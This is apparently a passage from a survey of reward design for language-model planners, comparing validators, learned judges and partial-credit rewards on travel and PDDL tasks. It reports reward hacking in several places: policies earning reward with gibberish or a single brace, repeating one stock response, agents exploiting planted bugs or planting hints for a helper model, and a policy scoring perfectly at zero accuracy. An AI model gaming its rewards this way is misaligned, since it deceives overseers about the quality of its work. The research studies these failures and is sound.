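Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a simpler curve to best-of-N than to the training results in the previous section. The curve is R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which reaches only 5.9 at N = 1,000, so best-of-N moves away from ordinary outputs slowly as N grows.

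Repeated revision can go wrong much faster, because the planner writes new text in response to the judge. When Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B judge and revise its own mathematics programs, accuracy fell to 10.2%, from 39.4% without any search. The model had started adding explanations in ordinary language, which raised the score because they shared words with the problem, but the programs no longer ran. Also giving the judge the program's output and a check that it could run raised accuracy to 42.2%.

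### Sampling fewer plans and trusting the score less

The simplest remedy is to limit N. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best N from a sample of answers with both judge scores and true scores, but somebody has to supply the true scores. In the travel example, it should give an N of four.

The best limit also depends on the penalty for a bad plan. If a valid plan gains 1 and an accepted invalid one loses c, submitting an accepted plan has positive expected value only if its chance of being valid exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4, both far above the weak planner's 16%. Stroebl and colleagues applied such penalties to programming problems and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and was zero when the penalty was high enough. A passing program tends to turn up early on easy problems,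 so further attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Softening the selection means choosing a plan at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large λ approaches best-of-N. In the travel example, with a very large pool, the best λ gives an expected quality of about 0.59, which is far better than best-of-50 but slightly worse than best-of-4.

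Softening may be more useful within a beam search, where it can keep a partial plan that the reward model has misjudged. Yu and colleagues found that it made the search 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a workable partial solution at a given step. Keeping more partial solutions also helped, but selection was still far from perfect even with 16. They also tried finishing each partial solution once and judging it only by the finished version's score. This improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points, although the same imperfect model did the scoring. They measured these gains at single selection steps, so the effect on final answers is less certain.

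### Letting a symbolic check decide

A program that knows the rules can remove illegal plans without relying on a judge's opinion. Shao, You and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, built this into a beam search called RNSP:

1. A language model proposes several next actions for each partial plan.
2. A program deletes actions that break a rule.
3. The search keeps the partial plans with the highest estimated values.
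4. When a plan ends, the program checks each goal condition and passes the result back to every earlier state on the path.

For each condition, a state records the best result that any path through it has achieved. The state's overall value is the lowest of these results, so a good hotel can't make up for going over budget. This rule can overrate a state when conditions conflict. In the Sussman problem, one path might put A on B and another might put B on C. The starting state would then get the full score for both conditions, even if no path had achieved them together.

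The researchers compared RNSP with Tree of Thoughts, a search in which the language model rates partial solutions itself. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, or 28 or 30 in the variants. In the knapsack task, the planner picks ten coloured blocks, including certain required colours, to get the highest total score.

| Task | Model | Model rates itself | RNSP |
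|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 93% |
| Game of 28 | DeepSeek-V3 | 36% | 56% |
| Game of 30 | DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 70% |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 81% | 77% |
| Game of 28 | GPT-4o | 47% | 43% |
| Game of 30 | GPT-4o | 67% | 56% |
| Knapsack, best possible score | DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 72% |
| Travel, all constraints met | DeepSeek-V3 | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Travel, all constraints met | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 22.2% |

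The knapsack gain is large, and weaker models also improved a lot on the number games. But in all three games, GPT-4o did better when it rated itself. The travel percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the test probably had 45 trips, which would make RNSP's gains only two and five trips.

Shao and colleagues attribute the drop from the 24 game to the 28 game to self-evaluation that depends on familiar examples from the internet. That probably explains part of it, but RNSP with DeepSeek-V3 also fell by 37 points, so the new problems may have been harder. RNSP also learned its values from training problems, 100 for each number game, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of the rule checks.

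A symbolic check can accept a bad plan if the state it checks is wrong. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) has a language model predict the state after each action, then checks the goal either with a program or by asking the model. If the goal is to have block A on block B and the model wrongly predicts that it is there, even a perfect goal check will accept the plan. Running the plan validator VAL on the full plan from the real starting state would catch the error.

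### What changes when the search ends

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe a search reward as a temporary signal for one problem, whereas a training reward changes the model's later behaviour. If a developer discovers that a judge gives higher scores to plans with needless tool calls, they can replace the judge and rescore the saved plans. But if they have already trained a planner on that judge's scores, the planner will keep making needless calls after the judge is removed, and they have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

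Best-of-N is also limited to plans the original planner could write, whereas training can make a rare exploit common and then build on it. But search repeats its mistakes and its computation on every new problem, and replacing the reward model won't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as buying a ticket.

The distinction disappears when developers train on search results, a common practice that Wei and colleagues describe as turning search into lasting knowledge. With the planner and judge from the base-rate example, a training set of 1,000 accepted plans would contain about 840 invalid ones.

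## Which kind of reward suits which planning task?

The choice depends mainly on how much of a plan's quality a program can check. If a formal description covers nearly all of it, a validator can score plans exactly with little computation. Data-derived rewards help when developers have examples of solved tasks but no such description, or when a planner needs feedback on individual steps. Learned rewards are most useful for qualities that nobody has been able to write down as rules, but they are the easiest to exploit.

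| | Rule-based | Data-derived | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A formal description such as PDDL, or constraints that a program can check | Reference plans, known outcomes, or an environment that can restart midway | Labelled examples, or a capable model and a prompt |
| Cost to build | Writing rules and closing loopholes, which an audit found in 22% of command-line tasks | One solution per problem, or a set-up for trial runs | Little for a prompted judge; over 2,000 comparisons before the trained models of Gao and colleagues clearly beat chance |
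| Cost per score | One pass through the plan | A text comparison, or about eight continuations per step | At least one run of a neural network |
| Density of feedback | One score per plan, with partial credit on some scales | One score per plan from a reference, one per step from trial runs | One score per plan or per step |
| Typical false acceptance | Plans that fail for reasons outside the description, as 9 of 36 did on the robot arm of Xu and colleagues | Detours from which the model doing the trial runs recovers | Attempts in which the agent wrongly claims success |
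| Typical false rejection | Right answers in an unexpected form; rules for web tasks missed 44% of successes | Good plans that differ from the reference | Successes that leave no visible evidence |
| Transfer to new domains | VAL needs only a new description, but planners trained on its scores solved nothing in two new domains | New problems need new solutions or trial runs | Uneven: GPT-5's accuracy as a judge ranged from 46% to 85% across the tasks of Wang and colleagues |
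| Ease of exploitation | Low if the planner only writes a plan for VAL; agents with access to files exploited planted bugs in 35% of runs | Moderate: an agent learned to plant hints for the model that finished its task | High: one policy earned a perfect score while its accuracy fell to zero |

### What the scores cost

Training with a validator's reward can be slow even though each check takes little compute. Belcamino and colleagues needed about 54 hours for three epochs of supervised training on one graphics processor. An epoch with the VAL reward took about five times as long as a supervised one and used two processors, because the model had to write three plans for every problem before VAL could check them. Performance levelled off halfway through that epoch. One supervised epoch plus half an epoch with the reward therefore took about as long as 3.5 supervised epochs, which was no faster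 than training for three supervised epochs.

In return, the method needs no planner-made solutions after the warm start. This did not reduce planner use here, because a classical planner had already solved all 40,000 problems in the dataset. It would matter more on problems that planners cannot solve. When Fan and colleagues gave two classical planners five minutes for each of 48 large Blocksworld problems, OPTIC solved 22 and Fast Downward solved 13. The unsolved problems have no planner solutions to train on, but VAL can still check any plan that a language model writes for them.

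Judges usually take more compute per score. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter travel-planning agent with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as its judge. The judge first reviews the whole trajectory and, if it passes, compares the itinerary with the tool response from each turn. Agents could take up to eight turns, so if each check is one call, a full review takes up to eight calls, or 64 for a group of eight rollouts. If half the rollouts fail the first review, the maximum falls to 36.

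### When rules reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on mathematics problems with known answers. When the rules accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. A rule may fail to match 90° with 0.5π, for example. The rules also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

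The researchers then built a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked only the answers the rule had rejected. A seven-billion-parameter policy trained with the hybrid reached an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone, but training took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

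Fine-tuning the small model made it a more accurate judge but led to reward hacking. Its recall on the answers the rule had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy began earning rewards by writing a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. The policy's best version scored only 55.6%. The judge without fine-tuning also accepted meaningless symbols in 24% of separate tests, although the policy never learned to exploit this. A judge that isn't exploited in one training run may therefore still be exploited by a stronger policy.

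A discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing reasoning first, was more robust. During training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward GPT-4o would have given. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunities to affect the verdict.

These results apply only partly to planning. A mathematics verifier compares an answer with a stored one and may reject a correct answer written in a different form. VAL executes the plan, so it accepts any valid plan it can read, however unusual. Its avoidable rejections come from misspelt names and other formatting faults. A language model could correct these before VAL runs, which seems safer than using the language model to judge whether the plan works. The results apply more directly to web tasks, where a rule often compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

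### Travel planning as a mixed case

A program can add up the cost of a trip and check that a museum will be open, but it cannot determine whether the traveller will enjoy the museum. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel agents, divides its scoring accordingly. Programs check dates, tickets, rooms and any budget cap the user states. A price range that appears only in the traveller's profile does not count as a cap. An evaluator scores softer preferences, inferred from the profile, as 1, 0.5 or 0.

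Much of the training research uses an older benchmark, TravelPlanner, which leaves out most questions of taste. The agent searches a database of flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it satisfies all the hard constraints, which the user states, and all the commonsense constraints, which the agent isn't told, such as not choosing the same restaurant twice.

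Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained agents on this benchmark with the reward

r = f × (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

where f is 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The fractions of commonsense and hard constraints satisfied are c and h. C and H are 1 if the itinerary satisfies every constraint of that type, and P is 1 if it satisfies both types in full. The weights λ control how much partial credit the agent gets.

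An itinerary that satisfies seven of eight commonsense constraints and all five hard ones earns 0.875 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 out of 5 if every weight is 1, but 0 if only P counts.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same rewards on other models. The table shows the percentage of itineraries that passed. "By category" means that only C, H and P count. The reward in the last column gives partial credit at first and later removes it.

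| Study and model size | Full partial credit | By category | Pass or fail | Partial credit, then pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 8B | 39.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B | 42.3 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 3B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

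The pass-or-fail reward failed completely in all five runs of the 8B model, yet worked for a 1.5B model. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues first trained their models on successful examples. Their smallest model already passed 6.9% of the time, so a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 44% of the time if all trips were equally hard. The 8B model started at zero, so there were no successes to reinforce. Partial credit therefore seems most useful when the planner almost never succeeds, and supervised training can serve the same purpose. Many of the other differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

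With longer training, the 8B model reached 56.4% and the 32B model reached 56.9%. The 8B model needed less than a third of the computation to get close to its peak.

Partial credit has drawbacks too. Zhu and colleagues point out that all their weightings have the same best policy, since an itinerary that passes everything always earns the maximum. But a planner that cannot reach that policy may earn a higher average reward from partial credit than from passing some of the time. If it passes 40% of the time and otherwise writes unreadable output, it averages 2.0 out of 5. If it always breaks the same commonsense constraint, it never passes but averages 2.875. Full partial credit also lowered the average score of Wu and colleagues' 7B model on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the reward by category raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

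*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports reward hacking on TravelPlanner. Under the original scoring, hard constraints counted only after an itinerary had satisfied every easy one. The policy learned to send the same response to every query, because that response reliably satisfied some easy constraints. The researchers then paired easy constraints with hard ones, so that a hard constraint counted once its easy counterpart was satisfied.

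*DeepTravel* uses a learned reward throughout. DeepSeek-R1 applies human-written rubrics to check whether an itinerary is feasible and matches the tool responses. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts matched those of human evaluators on 82% of 200 cases. Human evaluators passed 66% of the 32B agent's itineraries before reinforcement learning and 82% afterwards, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1 as the agent. For an 8B agent, they passed 70% after training with both the overall review and the turn-by-turn checks, 66% without the overall review, and 58% without the turn-by-turn checks.

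In three months of use in a business travel app run by the ride-hailing company DiDi, the 32B agent had a pass rate of 82.6%. Even with a learned judge, it did worst on personal requirements, at 76.6%. An itinerary was supposed to pass only if it met all seven criteria, including personal requirements, so the overall pass rate should not have been higher than 76.6%. The discrepancy may be because many queries contained no personal requirements.

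Group trips are harder still, because a plan has to balance several people's wishes. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) reports that no current training framework covers them.

### Gates and sums

*Behavior2Trip* (2026) scores an itinerary as

R = R_format × (R_commonsense + R_preference)

and subtracts 1 if any tool call failed. The format score is a gate, because a badly formatted itinerary earns nothing for its content. But the commonsense and preference scores are added together, so a pleasing itinerary could make up for an impractical one.

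Suppose a program checks an itinerary against ten rules, and a judge scores it for taste from 0 to 1. The gate gives the taste score only if the itinerary satisfies all ten rules. The tiered score also gives the taste score in that case, but it gives any other itinerary the fraction of rules satisfied, minus 1.

| Itinerary | Rules satisfied | Taste | Sum | Gate | Tiered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
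| Affordable but dull | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delightful but over budget | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delightful but mostly impossible | 5 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The sum ranks the unaffordable trip first. Giving the rules more weight can prevent this. If the rules carry a total weight of w, breaking one of ten lowers the sum by w/10, while the judge's score for taste can raise it by at most 1. The weight therefore has to be above 10 to ensure that taste never outweighs a broken rule.

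With a plain gate, if every itinerary in a GRPO group breaks a rule, they all score 0 and the planner learns nothing from the group. The tiered score still ranks them, and it places any itinerary that satisfies all the rules above any that does not. Neither *DeepTravel* nor *Planner-R1* compares a gate with a sum of rule and judge scores, so the case for a gate here is based on arithmetic rather than a training result.

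Errors in a gate's rules add up. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 2% of good itineraries, independently of the others, the gate rejects 18% of them. The judge alone scores the itineraries that pass, so a planner can still learn to produce affordable trips that the judge overrates.

A rule's acceptances and rejections may not be equally reliable, and only the reliable ones should be final. A mathematics verifier is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, so Huang and colleagues have a model review only the answers the verifier rejects. A budget check is reliable when it rejects a trip, but a trip within budget can still be bad, so a judge should review the trips that pass.

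### Checks written by language models

Language models can write checks as code, which saves expert time, but a model that misunderstands the task will write the same mistake into the check. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded experience to catch such errors. Its agent acts in Minecraft and in ALFWorld, a simulated household. A language model predicts the result of each action, and a program compares the predictions with what happened. The language model then writes rules to explain the results, for example that mining a material fails with the wrong tool, and translates them into code.

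A program tests each rule on the recorded actions and discards rules that predict a wrong result. It then selects a small set of the remaining rules that corrects as many of the model's bad predictions as possible. The agent uses these rules like learned preconditions, to reject actions that would fail. The agent reached a 95% success rate in ALFWorld after six rounds of learning.

Recorded actions can only test a rule in situations the agent has encountered. A rule that is wrong in 2% of the cases where it applies has a 13% chance of passing all of 100 recorded cases. The records also show whether an action worked, but not whether a user would have wanted it. A reward function written by a language model therefore needs other tests too. Developers could run it on good plans, near misses and plans by a model told to cheat, as in the audit of command-line tasks. Approval from a second language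 model is weaker evidence, because different models often accept the same wrong answers.

### Repairing plans without training

Developers can also use a validator instead of a reward. The validator checks the plan, returns any errors to the model and prompts it to try again. Two of the robot-planning papers use SafePilot, which works this way. Fan and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B, and Xu and colleagues with Llama-8B, allowing up to three attempts.

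| Planner | First plan valid | Valid after repair | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1% | 25.0% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, after GRPO | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 0% | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| Llama-8B, supervised training only | 62% | 68% | 1.74 |
| Llama-8B, after GRPO | 74% | 77.5% | 1.50 |

Repair could not replace training for these small models. Even after GRPO, Llama-8B fixed few of its mistakes. Three independent attempts, each with a 74% chance of success, would solve 98% of problems if all were equally hard. The repair loop solved only 77.5%, so the model was probably failing repeatedly on the same difficult problems. GRPO did reduce the loop's token use, from about 2,180 tokens per problem after supervised training alone to about 1,783.

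On TravelPlanner, repair and other uses of rules during planning have done better than the best model trained by Wu and colleagues, which had a pass rate of 62.8%. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a pass rate of over 80%. It builds an itinerary in stages, with a validator checking the agent's work, and prevents later changes from breaking constraints that the itinerary already satisfies. Zhu and colleagues cite a result of 93.9% for a system that hands the constraints to an external solver.

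The two approaches can also be combined. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), the evaluator gives a reason for each broken constraint, and the system uses these reasons both in the training reward and to revise the plan. The system passed 36.8% of trips with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for ReAct, a standard way of running tool-using agents. The two systems also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to feedback. Still, a developer with a program that can check the rules should probably use it during planning, whether or not it also supplies a training reward.

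Like search, a repair loop uses extra computation on every new problem. It also needs feedback that the model can act on before anything irreversible happens. The model can use an error message that a hotel is €40 over budget to correct the plan, but a low taste score doesn't identify what to change.

### How well do frontier models plan?

Recent scores for large general models look contradictory:

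| Model | Test | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | TravelPlanner, 1,000 trips | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | TravelPlanner, 1,000 trips | 21.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | TravelPlanner | Below 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | Blocksworld and Grippers, 48 problems each | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four PDDL domains with safety constraints, 200 problems | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 200 problems | 31.0% |

None of these tests covers the newest models.

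GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.2, but Xu and colleagues tested it without intermediate reasoning, and its failures are consistent with that. In 73% of its plans, an action's preconditions did not hold, while only 0.5% broke a safety constraint and none had format errors. The model could write correctly formatted plans but failed to track the state, which step-by-step reasoning helps with. Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its default settings and list up to five retries. The two studies also used different domains and problems, and neither tested the same model with and without reasoning, so the size of reasoning's effect is uncertain.

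On TravelPlanner, GPT-5 satisfied all the user's stated requirements on 71.1% of trips, but all the commonsense constraints on only 23.4%. After 500 training steps with full partial credit, the 8B model of Zhu and colleagues satisfied all the stated requirements on 46.2% of trips and all the commonsense constraints on 69.0%. Much of its advantage over GPT-5 therefore came from learning rules that neither model was given in its prompt. Stating those rules in the prompt would be a much cheaper first step than training, at least for a model that already follows most of its instructions.
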